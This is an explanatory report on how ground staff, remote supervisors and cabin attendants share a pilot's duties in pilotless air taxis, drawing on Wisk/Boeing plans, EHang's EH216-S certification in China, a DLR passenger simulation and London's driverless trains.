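Vertiport staff are to be trained in customer service and know the operation well. Boeing and Wisk leave these workers' exact qualifications and licenses to regulators, and list no qualifications for the remote staff. This may not matter much for the briefing, since federal rules already let a charter company use an approved person or a recording. The remote job is harder to compare with anything in the current rules for small aircraft, where the pilot is often the only crew member and handles emergencies in the cabin. A regulator could treat it as a call-center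 job or as closer to a flight attendant's, and the two would require very different training.

### A passenger falls ill

If a passenger has chest pains ten minutes into the 20-minute flight from the previous section, the passenger or someone in the next seat presses the help button, and a remote hospitality manager answers.

A call from the cabin is probably the only way anyone on the ground would learn of a medical emergency aboard. Boeing and Wisk list such emergencies, along with battery and motor failures, among the events that the aircraft's automation should normally begin to handle by itself. Sensors can detect a battery failure, but the companies describe none that would detect a heart attack and mention no camera in the cabin, so if a passenger traveling alone fainted, nobody might know until the doors opened.

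The documents differ on who decides to divert. In Wisk's answers to the public, a hospitality manager will assess the situation, advise the passengers and then "direct the aircraft" onward or to an alternate vertiport. Under the 2023 plan, the supervisor makes that decision and has final authority over changes to the flight.

The public answers are most likely shorthand for a process in which the hospitality manager recommends a diversion and the supervisor orders it. The supervisor has to be involved anyway, because someone must check that the aircraft has enough energy, ask controllers for a new clearance and find out whether the landing area is free. A hospitality manager cannot do most of this. If Wisk does mean that the manager can redirect the aircraft alone, the manager would be making decisions that belong to the pilot in command and would need the training for them.

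The aircraft keeps flying during the conversation, covering two nautical miles a minute at 120 knots. If the hospitality manager spends two minutes on questions and the supervisor spends one on arrangements, the aircraft will be six nautical miles farther along, with only seven minutes left in the flight. By then the destination may be nearly as close as any alternate.

In a medical emergency, the nearest landing site may not be the best one. Boeing and Wisk expect some small landing sites to be on top of skyscrapers and parking garages, where paramedics would have to climb to reach the passenger. An emergency landing zone on a golf course might be only two minutes away but have nobody there. The companies prefer to divert to other vertiports because those have services for passengers. To choose well, the supervisor, who knows the aircraft, needs to work with the hospitality manager, who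 knows where an ambulance can arrive first.

If the aircraft diverts to a vertiport, the ground crew there would receive it, the hospitality staff would open the doors, and the emergency services that the remote manager called would take over. On a flight this short, the aircraft may well land before the ambulance arrives.

Boeing and Wisk do not say who judges how ill the passenger is. Airlines can consult doctors on the ground by radio or phone, and a similar service would suit an operations center, but the plan does not include one. It also does not cover what happens if a hospitality manager wants to land at once but the supervisor, who has not heard the passenger, considers the alternate site worse than the destination. Letting the supervisor listen to the call would help, and a sick passenger would perhaps count as one of Wisk's "extreme circumstances". The supervisor could hand the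 other two aircraft to colleagues in the meantime, as the plan allows in emergencies.

### Leaving the aircraft away from a vertiport

According to Wisk, the Gen 6 can keep flying safely after losing up to two of its twelve lift fans. If more than two fail, the aircraft starts an emergency landing at one of the designated sites along its route, which could be a golf course.

Boeing and Wisk choose such places because few people are likely to be there, which protects people on the ground but leaves nobody waiting to help the passengers out. On a normal flight, the staff open the doors, and the supervisor and ground crew together verify that the motors have shut down. On the golf course, the supervisor would have to judge from the data alone whether the rotors had stopped, then tell the remote hospitality staff, who would tell the passengers. This requires a working connection. The plan calls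 for the command link to cover all emergency branches of the route, so it should work at the landing site too, unless the failure that brought the aircraft down also damaged the radio.

The passengers' other source of instructions is the safety briefing, which covers emergencies. They may have to combine the two sources under pressure. They should get out quickly if there is smoke in the cabin, but wait if the rotors are still turning. A pilot aboard would see both hazards and tell them what to do. The remote staff might know about the rotors but not the smoke, and the passengers may not be able to see every rotor.

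Federal rules require certain evacuation tasks, which usually include helping passengers who cannot get out alone. With no crew aboard, the company could assign these tasks only to people at a distance. Wisk expects passengers who use wheelchairs to be able to move themselves into their seats, with ground crew helping them board. After a landing in a field, the help would have to come from the other passengers. The Wisk and Boeing documents do not say whether the briefing would ask passengers to help, as airlines ask people in exit rows.

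### A passenger who cannot follow the video

Some passengers can't see, hear or understand a video briefing. Wisk's *Safe, Everyday Flight for Everyone* describes the company's work in progress on a cabin interface with audio announcements, captions, American Sign Language interpretation, a screen reader, and larger or bolder text. The list doesn't include other spoken languages, which a visitor from abroad would probably need more than any of these features.

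Vertiport staff could also brief the person directly. This is better if they have the time and skill, but a study that Wisk commissioned gives some reason for doubt. For *eVTOL Air Taxis*, Wisk and the consultancy ReD Associates studied eight disabled residents of the San Francisco Bay Area. One of them, an engineer called Alex, is Deaf and uses a wheelchair. Before a taxi ride, she sent the driver written instructions on where to stop and how to help her in. The driver parked too far from the curb, loaded the wheelchair and stood waiting, so she crawled along the pavement to the car and bruised both legs. She told the researchers that this happens a few times a month.

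Wisk and ReD acknowledge that eight people are too few to show how common such failures are, and a taxi driver is not trained vertiport staff. Still, the case shows that sending information ahead doesn't help if the person at the door doesn't act on it. Wisk and ReD recommend better training and shared industry standards for staff, which bears directly on the question of licenses that the 2023 plan leaves open.

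Under the procedures so far, the ground crew make sure that every passenger has been briefed, and the supervisor verifies this. Neither check shows whether the passenger understood the briefing. A short question before departure, such as "Can you show me how to open your door?", would test this better than another confirmation, and only someone at the aircraft could ask it.

### The help button

A charter passenger who smells smoke can tell the pilot, who judges how serious it is. On the Boeing and Wisk aircraft, the help button calls the remote hospitality staff, and passengers can also use it to "trigger contingency or emergency scenarios". Boeing and Wisk do not explain whether one press does both, or which procedure would start.

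Other descriptions give passengers a smaller role. Both of Wisk's lists of public questions mention only that passengers can make a call, after which somebody on the ground decides what to do. The Aerospace America article states that passengers will have no ability to intervene "in an emergency or otherwise". That sentence follows Lovegren's remark that the aircraft has no cockpit, so it may mean only that passengers have no flight controls. If it means that they cannot intervene at all, it contradicts the plan.

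The risk of misuse depends heavily on whether pressing the button is enough to start a procedure. A child might press it, or a nervous passenger might do so in a gust. If that caused a diversion, the aircraft would use some of its energy reserve and occupy a landing area that another flight might need. At worst, it would make an unnecessary landing on a golf course with four people aboard. Conversely, passengers who know that the button can make the aircraft land might hesitate to press it for chest pains that could be indigestion.

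The supervisor can override an automatic emergency procedure while the command link works, presumably including one that a passenger has started. Wisk also writes that the aircraft checks commands from the ground before following them, and that no available command can make it behave unsafely. If the button starts the same stored procedures as those commands, a false alarm would be more of a nuisance than a danger, though Wisk makes this promise only about commands from the ground.

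Boeing and Wisk do not mention a way to cancel or confirm a button press, or any separate buttons for questions and emergencies. Motional, which develops driverless taxis, puts three buttons of different shapes under its passenger screens so that people with impaired vision can tell them apart. The same idea would suit an air taxi, where pressing the wrong button has greater consequences because an aircraft cannot pull over.

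While the command link is working, it seems best for the call button only to open a call, so that a trained person can ask what is wrong and the supervisor can order whatever is needed. The best case for letting a passenger start a landing is when the link is lost and nobody on the ground can order one. Wisk promises that passengers can use the call button "at all times", but if the call travels over the command link, it would fail when the link does. The planned cabin Wi-Fi might carry the call separately. The hospitality manager could then talk to the passenger, but the supervisor still could not divert the aircraft.

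Controllers expect an aircraft that has lost its link to follow its last clearance, and they keep other traffic away on that basis. If a passenger could press a button to leave the route while the link was down, the aircraft would have to signal the change itself, for example with a different transponder code, and nobody could cancel a false alarm. However, Boeing and Wisk expect lost links to be very rare, so false alarms during one should be rarer still, and an unnecessary landing at a staffed vertiport does less harm than leaving a stroke patient with no way to land early. Sending the aircraft to an empty field would be much harder to justify, so the companies could limit the button to vertiports.

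## EHang's EH216-S and flights with people and no pilot in China

Wisk is still testing its aircraft, so its division of work on the ground is mostly a plan. EHang, a company in Guangzhou, makes the EH216-S, a smaller aircraft with two seats and 16 rotors that carries people with no pilot aboard. The Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) certified the aircraft in 2023, and in 2025 it certified the first two companies to carry people in it. The CAAC's documents set a minimum number of people on the ground and specify what they must be able to see, hear and control.

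### How the CAAC certified the EH216-S

EHang applied for a type certificate in December 2020. No airworthiness standard applied to a passenger aircraft without a pilot, so the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) wrote special conditions for the EH216-S and issued them in February 2022. China presented the English text to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, in the paper *Special Conditions for EHang EH216-S Unmanned Aircraft System* (2022).

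The special conditions treat the aircraft, the ground control station and the data links between them as one system, and the type certificate covers all three. The flight manual must list the ground station's approved parts and software versions, so EHang can't freely move ground control to other equipment.

The CAAC approved the EH216-S's type certificate on October 12, 2023, according to the *Type Certificate Data Sheet*, the authority's short summary of the certified design and its limits. EHang's account in 50skyshades, *EH216-S Passenger-Carrying UAV Type Certified by Civil Aviation Administration of China*, says the tests covered crashworthiness, fire resistance, toxic gases, data links and ground control stations.

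EHang also needed a production certificate to manufacture the aircraft and a standard airworthiness certificate for the finished aircraft. It had all three by January 2025, according to China Daily's *EVTOL made by China's EHang completes demo flight in downtown Shanghai* (2025).

The companies that run the flights need a fourth document, the operator certificate. The CAAC issued the first two certificates on March 28, 2025. 50skyshades' *EHang EH216-S eVTOL Operators Obtain Air Operator Certificates* reports that one went to EHang General Aviation, a wholly owned subsidiary of EHang. The other went to Heyi Aviation, also called Hey Airlines, in Hefei. *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (2026) reports that EHang founded Heyi in 2024 with the body that manages Hefei's state-owned assets. EHang therefore owns all or part of both operators. This should make it easier to pass lessons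 from the flights to the designers, but the staff who would report a design fault work for the group that sells the aircraft.

### Where and when it may fly

Under the first version of the data sheet, from October 2023, the EH216-S may fly only by day, over sparsely populated areas, within sight of the people who control it, in airspace isolated from other traffic, and no higher than 120 meters above the ground. It may not fly in known or forecast rain, snow, thunderstorms, icing, sandstorms or heavy fog, and it must land with at least 25 percent of its battery charge left.

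These limits make the work on the ground much easier. A supervisor in the Boeing and Wisk plan has to deal with controllers and other aircraft around large airports, while staff who run a short flight in isolated airspace should rarely have to. The special conditions still require the aircraft to detect and avoid obstacles and other uncrewed aircraft, and to alert ground staff when it leaves its planned route to do so.

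EHang advertises a maximum design speed of 130 kilometers per hour, but passengers will not travel that fast. The aircraft's data sheet sets a limit of 90 kilometers per hour in level flight and 105 in any phase of flight.

The data sheet prohibits "water operation", including takeoffs, landings and forced landings, but EHang interprets this flexibly. In an October 2023 statement, published by 50skyshades as *EHang Continues to Promote Operations and Commercial Deployment of EH216-S*, the company accepted that the aircraft will not operate over water but said that lakes, rivers and the seaside will not be off limits for sightseeing. Such flights are compatible with the ban if the aircraft stays close enough to the shore to reach land after a failure. In Shanghai, for example, EHang began trial flights on a route beside the Huangpu River in January 2025. The people who plan such a route decide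 how much room the aircraft has to respond to a failure.

EHang describes all these limits as a first phase that it agreed with the CAAC, and it expects to lift them in stages. The flights in Hefei take place over Luogang Park, which has few residents but may have many visitors. It is unclear whether the CAAC would consider the park sparsely populated, as the limits require, when it is busy.

### Job titles and licenses

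The data sheet uses three terms for the people on the ground.

| Chinese | Literal meaning | Who this is |
|---|---|---|
| 远程机组 | Remote crew | Everyone who takes a direct part in operating the aircraft |
| 远程操控员 | Person who operates and controls from a distance | The "remote operator", of whom there must be at least two |
| 观测员 | Person who observes | The observer, whom the company adds as needed |

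None of these titles contains the ordinary Chinese word for a pilot, 飞行员. The data sheet does not put either of the two "remote operators" in charge of the other and names no pilot in command. The special conditions require clear limits of authority when several control stations and crews take part in a flight, so EHang would have to set those limits in its manuals.

The special conditions require EHang to consider factors including the monitoring workload, data link failures, and the possibility that a crew member becomes incapacitated when it works out the smallest safe crew. A second person is the obvious safeguard against incapacitation, though the data sheet does not give the reason for requiring two people.

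The data sheet lists the minimum crew of two under the ground control station, and the special conditions cover the case where one station controls several aircraft. The station must then clearly show which aircraft the crew is controlling and warn of conflicting flight plans before takeoff. Two people might therefore be enough for more than one aircraft, if the CAAC agreed. For now, with one aircraft in the air, there are at least two people per aircraft, while Boeing and Wisk want one person for every three.

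The aircraft must stay within sight of the "remote crew", which includes the observers. EHang said in 2023 that it would post extra observers in places that the "operators" at the control station cannot see. This means an observer halfway along the route could keep the aircraft in sight for the whole crew, while the people who can send it commands see it only on a screen. The observer needs a fast and reliable way to reach them, but neither EHang's statement nor the data sheet describes one. Observers add to the cost, and a longer route needs more of them.

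The data sheet does not specify a license for either job, but the staff may still need one, because a data sheet describes an aircraft and its limits. Rules for staff would more naturally belong in CCAR-92, the CAAC's safety regulations for operating uncrewed aircraft, under which it issued the operator certificates.

The special conditions require that the crew be able to do its normal work at the control station without exceptional strength, skill or alertness, and without excessive fatigue. EHang could reasonably train people who are not airline pilots to do this. Emergencies are harder, because the crew may have to make a decision it has practiced only in training. Fei Weixin, an executive at EHang's Hefei branch, says the company is building up training and maintenance businesses in the city, but *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* does not describe the courses.

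### Why the certificate is for "human-carrying" flights

This distinction rests on the Chinese word 载人, which literally means "carrying people". ICAO's *中国民航标准《亿航EH216-S无人驾驶航空器系统专用条件》简介* (2022), the Chinese version of the paper on the special conditions, uses it where the English version has "passenger-carrying". The two expressions mean the same thing for the aircraft, but for the operators there is a legal difference, which EHang explains in an article about the certificates.

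According to EHang, Chinese licensing rules reserve "passenger transportation" for regular flights that the airline cannot cancel at will, with tickets on public sale and published or shared routes. "Human-carrying" flights can also be commercial, but the operator may change or cancel them because of the weather or a lack of customers. It sells tickets through its own channels, such as a counter at a park entrance, and often flies a route that nobody else uses.

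This gives customers less certainty but should make it easier for staff to refuse a flight when rain is forecast, because nobody is depending on it to get to work. A supervisor on a busy air taxi network would be under much more pressure to let the aircraft fly.

The certificate also describes the operation as "hovering flight". EHang says this means the aircraft may circle and travel along a route but must land where it took off. The two operators can therefore sell round-trip rides, but not one-way trips across town. EHang says it is working with the CAAC on approval for flights between two places.

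Landing at the starting point avoids several problems that Wisk faces. The staff who seat the passengers are also there when they return, and no one has to reserve a landing area elsewhere. People who know how to open the doors are always nearby unless the aircraft has to land along the route.

### Whether the public can buy a ticket

EHang's descriptions suggest that paid flights have already begun. *EH216-S Completes Central Asia’s First Pilotless Human-Carrying eVTOL Flight*, an EHang press release of August 10, 2026, describes the aircraft as "now commercially operated" under the Chinese operator certificates. EHang's website calls the EH216-S the world's first "commercially operational" aircraft of its kind.

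About two weeks later, EHang's founder, Hu Huazhi, told investors that approval for commercial flights with people in Hefei had been delayed, according to 吴 (2026), *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引*, an article by Wu Zepeng in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily. Hu attributed the delay to a serious accident in late June involving a piloted light sport aircraft. The accident had no direct connection with EHang, but it made regulators more cautious across the industry. EHang withdrew its 2026 revenue forecast of 600 million yuan.

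The two accounts are compatible only if "commercially operated" means that the operators hold certificates for commercial flights. EHang wrote in 2025 that the certificate lets its holders offer paid flights, but selling tickets to the public evidently needs a further approval. When National Business Daily visited Luogang Park in mid-July, people could reserve a flight through a phone app, but the site was still in trial operation and was not allowed to sell tickets to the public. Soha's *Taxi bay Trung Quốc sắp thử ở Hà Nội*, a Vietnamese report, adds that the August flights were mainly for invited guests.

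State media described the same situation differently in September. *Testbetrieb für Passagierflüge in geringer Flughöhe* (2026) announced the official start of a commercial trial phase, while *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* described commercial operation as still in the future. In late November, *EHang Aktie*, an article for German investors, still listed regular paid service in China among the things EHang lacked. Public ticket sales had therefore probably not begun by then, although some trial flights may have earned money in other ways.

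Soha reports that the plan for Hefei is four aircraft and 14 flights a day, at an introductory fare of 299 yuan per person. EHang's chief operating officer, Wang Zhao, said this fare would roughly cover the cost of a flight. If both seats were full on every flight, fares would bring in 8,372 yuan a day, or about $1,200. That would have to pay for at least two people at the control station, any observers, the landing site staff, electricity and maintenance. The budget looks tight, which explains why EHang would want one crew to handle several aircraft.

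The flight counts come from the company. Fei puts the total in Hefei at more than 5,000, and EHang reports nearly 100,000 safe flights for the whole EH216 series. Neither count comes with a definition of a safe flight, so it is unclear whether they include flights that ended in unplanned landings. EHang also reports that trial passengers gave an average rating of 4.94 out of 5. Invited guests are likely to give more generous ratings than paying passengers, and passengers can judge a flight's comfort much better than its safety.

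### What the staff can see and order

EHang names five functions of its command-and-control center: monitoring, dispatching, controlling, early warning and centralized management. For monitoring, a display shows each aircraft's battery level, altitude, speed, attitude and position, and staff can talk to passengers over live video and audio. Dispatching means planning routes and coordinating several aircraft in the air. Centralized management seems to be much the same work for a whole fleet.

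Early warning covers problems with the communication network. The center warns the aircraft and takes "corresponding measures", which EHang does not specify. This can help while the network is getting worse, but the warning would not arrive if the network had already failed.

The control function matters most for the division of authority. If an aircraft malfunctions, staff can control it remotely and land it at the nearest available place. The special conditions also include a section on manual flight, in which the crew directly controls the aircraft's movement. The controls must be easy to use and hard to misuse, and the system must keep every command within the aircraft's safe flight limits.

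Wisk deliberately gives its supervisor no such control. The EHang crew are supervisors while the aircraft follows its route, but they would become remote pilots if they took over by hand. EHang does not explain whether they would use a stick or only pick a landing place on a screen. If they steer, they need to see the aircraft or have good pictures from it.

The special conditions require a cabin camera, and the ground station must show both the inside and outside of the cabin. The cabin and the ground station must each be able to call the other, with calls answered automatically. The video could let staff notice that a passenger has fainted, which they might miss under the Boeing and Wisk plan.

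The special conditions require duplicate links for commands, flight data and communication, but not for the camera's video. The data sheet specifies 4G mobile networks, and when the system uses commercial networks it must have more than one provider. If one provider's network fails, the crew should keep the controls and the voice connection but might lose the video.

### What the aircraft does alone

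The special conditions require the EH216-S to fly its flight plan autonomously, without its flight control depending on the data link. If a motor or propeller fails, the crew must not have to act immediately to keep the others running. An aircraft with 16 rotors can lose some of them and stay in the air, so people on the ground should have time to think.

EHang's descriptions of an emergency leave it unclear who chooses what happens next. According to EHang, a fail-safe system aboard monitors the aircraft's health and decides whether to continue or make an emergency landing. On its command center page, however, EHang says that the ground system automatically chooses another route and that staff land the aircraft by remote control. These could be successive steps, in which the aircraft acts first and people intervene if it chooses poorly. The order matters because staff who expect the aircraft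 to decide may wait too long, while intervening early may interrupt a sound automatic landing.

If the link fails completely, the aircraft must try to reconnect and be able to keep flying independently and respond to its own condition. The special conditions require EHang to write the procedure for each situation into the flight manual, but do not prescribe whether the aircraft should finish the loop, turn back or land. Any of the three could be safe on a short loop in isolated airspace, where far fewer people need to know in advance which it will do than on a route shared with airliners.

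### Who does what on a sightseeing flight

Before two visitors can fly a loop over Luogang Park, somebody has to compare the forecast with the list of forbidden weather. Somebody also has to check that the temperature is between 5 and 40 degrees Celsius, that the loaded aircraft weighs no more than 620 kilograms, and that the control station's computers and backup power supply are each at least half charged. The data sheet sets these limits but doesn't assign the checks to anyone. The remote crew could do most of them from the control station, but they couldn't weigh the visitors from there.

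The staff who inspect and charge the EH216-S should be under less time pressure than Wisk's. EHang says a full charge takes two hours, while Wisk plans for 15 minutes. The 14 flights a day are shared among four aircraft, so each makes only three or four. The special conditions also require a maintenance manual with inspection intervals.

Somebody must then brief the visitors and check their seat belts. A person at the aircraft is the best choice, although the remote crew could give instructions over the speaker and check the belts through the camera. The briefing should cover the fire extinguisher, because the special conditions require one that passengers can reach and use, and no crew member is aboard to use it for them.

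The station crew selects the route, and the design must make routes easy to recognize and tell apart. The aircraft takes off and flies the route while the crew and any observers watch. If a visitor feels ill, the crew can see and talk to them and land the aircraft early. The starting point is usually the best place to land, since it is close and has staff.

The table sets this out using the six groups of duties that a charter pilot holds alone.

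| Duty | Who holds it on an EH216-S flight |
|---|---|
| Flying | The aircraft, but the remote crew can take control |
| Deciding | The remote crew chooses the route; in an emergency, the aircraft or the crew may choose the landing |
| Checking the aircraft | No job title in the data sheet; presumably maintenance staff |
| Caring for passengers | The remote crew by voice and camera; presumably site staff for the briefing and seat belts |
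| Speaking to air traffic control | No job title in the data sheet; isolated airspace reduces the need |
| Answering for the outcome | The company holds the operator certificate; the data sheet names no pilot in command |

The gap in the last row is the most important. If a flight went wrong after two people at a station, an observer in the park and an automatic system had each acted, investigators would need to know whose decision was final. A small company can settle this with a clear internal rule, but passengers would have no way to know it.

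### Flights abroad in 2026

EHang says it has flown the EH216-S in 23 countries. Most of these flights were demonstrations, which need permission for an event rather than an ongoing service. In August 2026, Kazakhstan's transport minister, Nurlan Sauranbayev, rode in an EH216-S over a sports venue in Astana. EHang writes that Kazakhstan had adopted its first rules for eVTOLs, vertiports and drone traffic management two months earlier, but mentions no rules for staff in its summary. Later in August, EHang (2026) reported the first public flight in Hong Kong, under a government trial program meant to produce data for future rules.

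Two more demonstrations followed in November. On November 11, the EH216-S flew in Colombo, Sri Lanka, which EHang describes as the first flight of its pilotless eVTOL in South Asia, according to ETV Bharat's *Japan* (2026). The same report shows a passenger aboard the aircraft at the Japan Aviation Academy in Kai, Yamanashi Prefecture. Africanews' *Japan* reports that one passenger flew 380 meters along the academy's runway, and that a second flight of 1,800 meters above the nearby Kamanashi River had nobody aboard.

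Neither report covers what the Japanese or Sri Lankan regulators required of people on the ground. The organizers of the Japanese flights seem to have limited the risk by keeping the passenger's flight within view of one person standing beside the runway, and by carrying no passenger on the longer flight over the river. Neither flight shows how a crew would manage a longer trip with someone aboard.

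Sri Lanka is also the first country in EHang's "Fast Track" program, through which the company offers its Chinese certificates and experience to foreign regulators. EHang hopes to cut the wait for commercial service from years to months. According to Soha, Vietnam is the second country, and the trials planned in Hanoi include an operations center and a system for managing drone traffic. Foreign regulators could save much time by relying on the CAAC's tests of the aircraft. The Chinese staffing rules are harder to transfer because they were written for short daytime flights in isolated airspace. A regulator that allows longer routes would have to decide again how many people should watch and which of them is in charge.

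## A crew member aboard who does not fly the aircraft

Neither Wisk nor EHang puts staff in the cabin, so no employee is there to help if a passenger faints in flight or has to get out in a field. A company could instead send an attendant who looks after the passengers and has no flying duties. *Experiencing Urban Air Mobility*, by Papenfuss, Stolz and colleagues, describes a NASA vision of air taxi services at an intermediate stage of development, in which the pilot in command may be on the ground while a crew member who is not a pilot travels with the passengers.

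### What the attendant would do

Papenfuss and colleagues describe the attendant simply as responsible for the passengers' safety and wellbeing during the flight. The tasks in the table are based on what a charter pilot does in the cabin today and on the emergencies that people would handle remotely under the Boeing and Wisk plan.

| Task | What staff on the ground could do | What takes someone aboard |
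|---|---|---|
| Checking the cabin | Inspect it at the vertiport | Check belts and bags again in flight |
| Briefing | Show a video and answer questions | Repeat the instructions before an emergency landing if the connection has failed |
| Watching passengers | Use a cabin camera, as on the EH216-S | Smell smoke, or feel that someone's skin is cold |
| Explaining a failure | Talk to passengers while the connection works | Talk to them when it does not |
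| First aid | Tell another passenger what to do | Give it when no other passenger can |
| Evacuation | Give instructions and report whether the rotors have stopped | Open the door and help people who cannot get out alone |
| Informing the ground | Question the passengers | Give a trained person's report |

On an ordinary flight, people on the ground could do nearly all of this by screen and voice. The attendant is hard to replace when someone needs first aid, the cabin fills with smoke, the aircraft lands away from a vertiport, or the connection fails. These events should be rare.

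An attendant could give only limited help in a medical emergency. An attendant cannot give chest compressions while wearing a seat belt during a landing, and a four-seat cabin has hardly any room for a patient to lie down. The attendant could, however, tell the supervisor how ill the passenger seems, without going through a hospitality manager. The company would have to settle beforehand how much the attendant's opinion counts in deciding whether to divert.

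### A simulated flight over Hamburg

Papenfuss and her colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested how passengers feel about having an attendant aboard. The tests were part of HorizonUAM, a project in which ten of the center's institutes studied urban air mobility.

Thirty people took part, 14 of them women, with an average age of 41. The researchers recruited them through small ads and personal contacts and paid them 10 euros an hour. Each participant sat in a stationary, full-size mock-up of a four-seat cabin and wore a mixed-reality headset, which combines live video of the surroundings with computer images. Participants saw the real cabin and anyone sitting in it, with a virtual Hamburg outside the windows.

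The participants imagined that they were on a business trip and had to catch a plane to an important meeting. The air taxi flew them from the city center to the airport in ten minutes, mostly 150 meters above the ground. It had no pilot aboard and was controlled by a person on the ground, whom this report calls a remote pilot. A tablet in the cabin displayed the route, speed, height and arrival time, and let participants call the control center.

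Each person made four flights, the first alone to get used to the simulator. They then made one flight with the attendant and one without, and the researchers varied which came first. On the fourth flight, the control center called to say that the landing site at the airport had closed because another air taxi had technical trouble. The aircraft would land elsewhere, and the passenger would take a train and arrive three minutes late. A few minutes later the original site reopened. Fifteen people had the attendant beside them on this flight, and the other 15 heard the news from a crew member over a voice connection.

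Two women aged 25 to 30 shared the role of attendant and followed a script. The attendant gave the same information as the tablet. She could answer questions and make small talk but did not offer further help on her own initiative.

At 11 points on each flight, participants rated how they felt by choosing one of five faces, from nervous and uneasy (1) to comfortable and safe (5). After each flight they filled in a questionnaire and gave a short interview. The table has some of the average questionnaire scores, which also run from 1 to 5, and higher is better.

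| Statement | Ordinary flight, attendant | Ordinary flight, alone | Changed destination, attendant | Changed destination, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I felt safe | 4.57 | 4.43 | 4.73 | 4.47 |
| I felt relaxed | 4.30 | 4.33 | 3.80 | 3.53 |
| I was satisfied with the information | 4.30 | 3.97 | 4.67 | 3.93 |
| It was easy to find information | 4.40 | 4.10 | 4.87 | 3.93 |

On the ordinary flights, Papenfuss and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between flying with the attendant and flying alone, either in the questionnaire or in the ratings during the flight. The ratings with the attendant were significantly better than on the first flight, by 0.22 points. But the first flight was always the one without an attendant, so the ratings may have improved only because people had become used to the simulator.

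When the destination changed, participants with the attendant tended to give better ratings during the flight, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). If the attendant made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 9% of the time, above the usual 5% cutoff. Ratings of wellbeing after the flight did not differ significantly either.

The largest difference in the table is in how easy it was to find information after the change. A simple test on the published averages would give a p-value of about 0.03 for that item. This is weak evidence, because the questionnaire had 18 items and chance alone will often produce one such result among that many. The difference is still plausible, since asking the person in the next seat is easier than looking for the right page on a tablet.

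The interviews gave clearer results. Of the 30 participants, 16 said they would not need an attendant, four considered one necessary, and eight wanted one while air taxis are new. Nine said an attendant conveys safety. Some found the attendant's role unclear, and some found her presence unpleasant, comparing it to sharing an elevator with a stranger. Twenty could imagine flying without a pilot aboard.

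### What the simulation could not test

Papenfuss and colleagues conclude that an attendant is not necessary but can increase wellbeing, especially when something goes wrong. The claim about wellbeing goes further than their data support, though they write elsewhere in the paper that they found no clear effect. With 30 participants, they could detect only large effects, and each group had just 15 people on the flight where the attendant seemed to matter most.

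The participants also had little fear of flying, averaging 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 4. Most of them gave the best possible rating most of the time, which left little room for the attendant to improve the ratings. People who are afraid of flying might gain much more from company, but they would be unlikely to volunteer. The headset also narrowed the participants' view, so they could easily overlook the person beside them.

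Another virtual-reality study, by Janotta and Hogreve, found that a pilot aboard who supervised the flight did increase trust, especially among people who avoid risks. Papenfuss and her colleagues suggest that the pilot's more active role may explain why the results differ. Passengers may find someone who can intervene in the flight more reassuring than company alone. If so, an attendant with no controls would reassure them less than a pilot would.

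Nothing dangerous happened in the simulator. Nobody fell ill, smelled smoke or had to get out after an unplanned landing. The worst event was a possible three-minute delay, and of the 13 people it made uncomfortable, nine disliked having to change to public transport, which an attendant cannot prevent. The study therefore measures how much comfort an attendant adds when passengers already have a working voice connection. It does not measure an attendant's value in emergencies where ground staff could not help, so an operator could not use it to show that attendants are unnecessary for safety.

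The group has published more about the simulator but no new test of an attendant. In *How does it feel to fly in an air taxi?*, Ernst, Laudien and colleagues (2025) compared four versions of the headset set-up with 12 participants and explained how they improved the best one for the 30-person study. *How an urban air taxi system might work*, a DLR magazine article about the finished project, summarizes the attendant result more carefully than the paper does. It reports that an attendant did not significantly increase perceived safety on ordinary flights, but that participants tended to feel more comfortable with one aboard when the schedule changed.

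### Attendants on London's driverless trains

The Docklands Light Railway in London has run trains without drivers for decades. Its operator, KeolisAmey (2025), puts a passenger service agent on every train. A central computer moves the trains, and in normal operation staff only have to close the doors.

On the Docklands Light Railway, the attendant usually controls the doors from a panel beside one of them. The attendant closes all the other doors, looks along the train to see that nobody is stuck, and then closes the last one. The train leaves once the system detects that every door has locked. The attendant also checks tickets and helps passengers, according to the Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Dangerous train door incident at Bank station on the Docklands Light Railway* (2017).

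Attendants can also drive the trains, which have no cab but have a small console behind a locked panel at each end (UKTram). Mike Warwicker, an attendant interviewed in *Things you only know if you're a DLR operator* (FitzGerald, 2019), drives trains to and from the depot and takes manual control when they break down.

The door procedure makes the train dependent on its attendant. In 2007 a train left a station without him and waited at the next one for about ten minutes until he caught up, according to The Register (2007). The company that ran the railway at the time said that passengers had never been in danger and that the control center could have taken over the train. An air taxi could not wait like this in the air, so its design should never make a safe landing depend on something only the attendant can do.

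A more serious incident happened at Bank station on February 6, 2017. A door closed on the drawstring of a passenger's coat, and the door's sensors did not detect it. She had freed only one arm when the train pulled away four seconds later. The train pulled the coat off her, but she was unhurt. The attendant was aboard but had closed the doors from the console at the front, where he depended on a camera to see them. The camera pointed the wrong way and did not show the door where she was standing. The railway's inspectors had reported the fault three months earlier, but a technician reset the monitor and closed the report without correcting the picture.

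The Rail Accident Investigation Branch concluded that staff must make a final check by eye, because door sensors can miss small objects. The railway then instructed attendants at Bank to use only the panels beside the doors. The case supports having a person on the spot, provided that person looks directly at the doors. An attendant who relies on a camera sees no more than someone in a control room would. Similarly, an air taxi attendant who ticks off "belts fastened" from a display adds nothing to the supervisor's check.

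Little is public about how the railway trains its attendants. The attendant at Bank had more than ten years in the job and held certificates for every part of it. Mattyblob, a user of a British railway forum, posted a copy of a job advert for 2020 that asked for safety experience and offered £45,000 a year, with half pay during training. This is only a forum post, but the terms suggest a proper course of training, as one would expect for people who may have to drive a train.

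The railway is a poor match for the attendant in the German study because rail attendants can drive the train. When the automation fails, a rail attendant unlocks the console and takes over. An air taxi attendant who could do the same would be a pilot. A train can also stop on the track while someone decides what to do, but an aircraft has to find a place to land. For an attendant who cannot fly, the nearest equivalent to taking over would be a way to make the aircraft land itself.

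### A landing that a passenger can start

Garmin Autoland can already land some small piloted aircraft without the pilot's help. Garmin, a maker of navigation equipment, designed it for cases where the pilot collapses. A passenger presses a dedicated button, or the system starts by itself when the pilot stops responding. SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* describes how it then takes full control, chooses an airport, flies there, lands, and tells the passengers how to get out. The system also radios controllers on its own.

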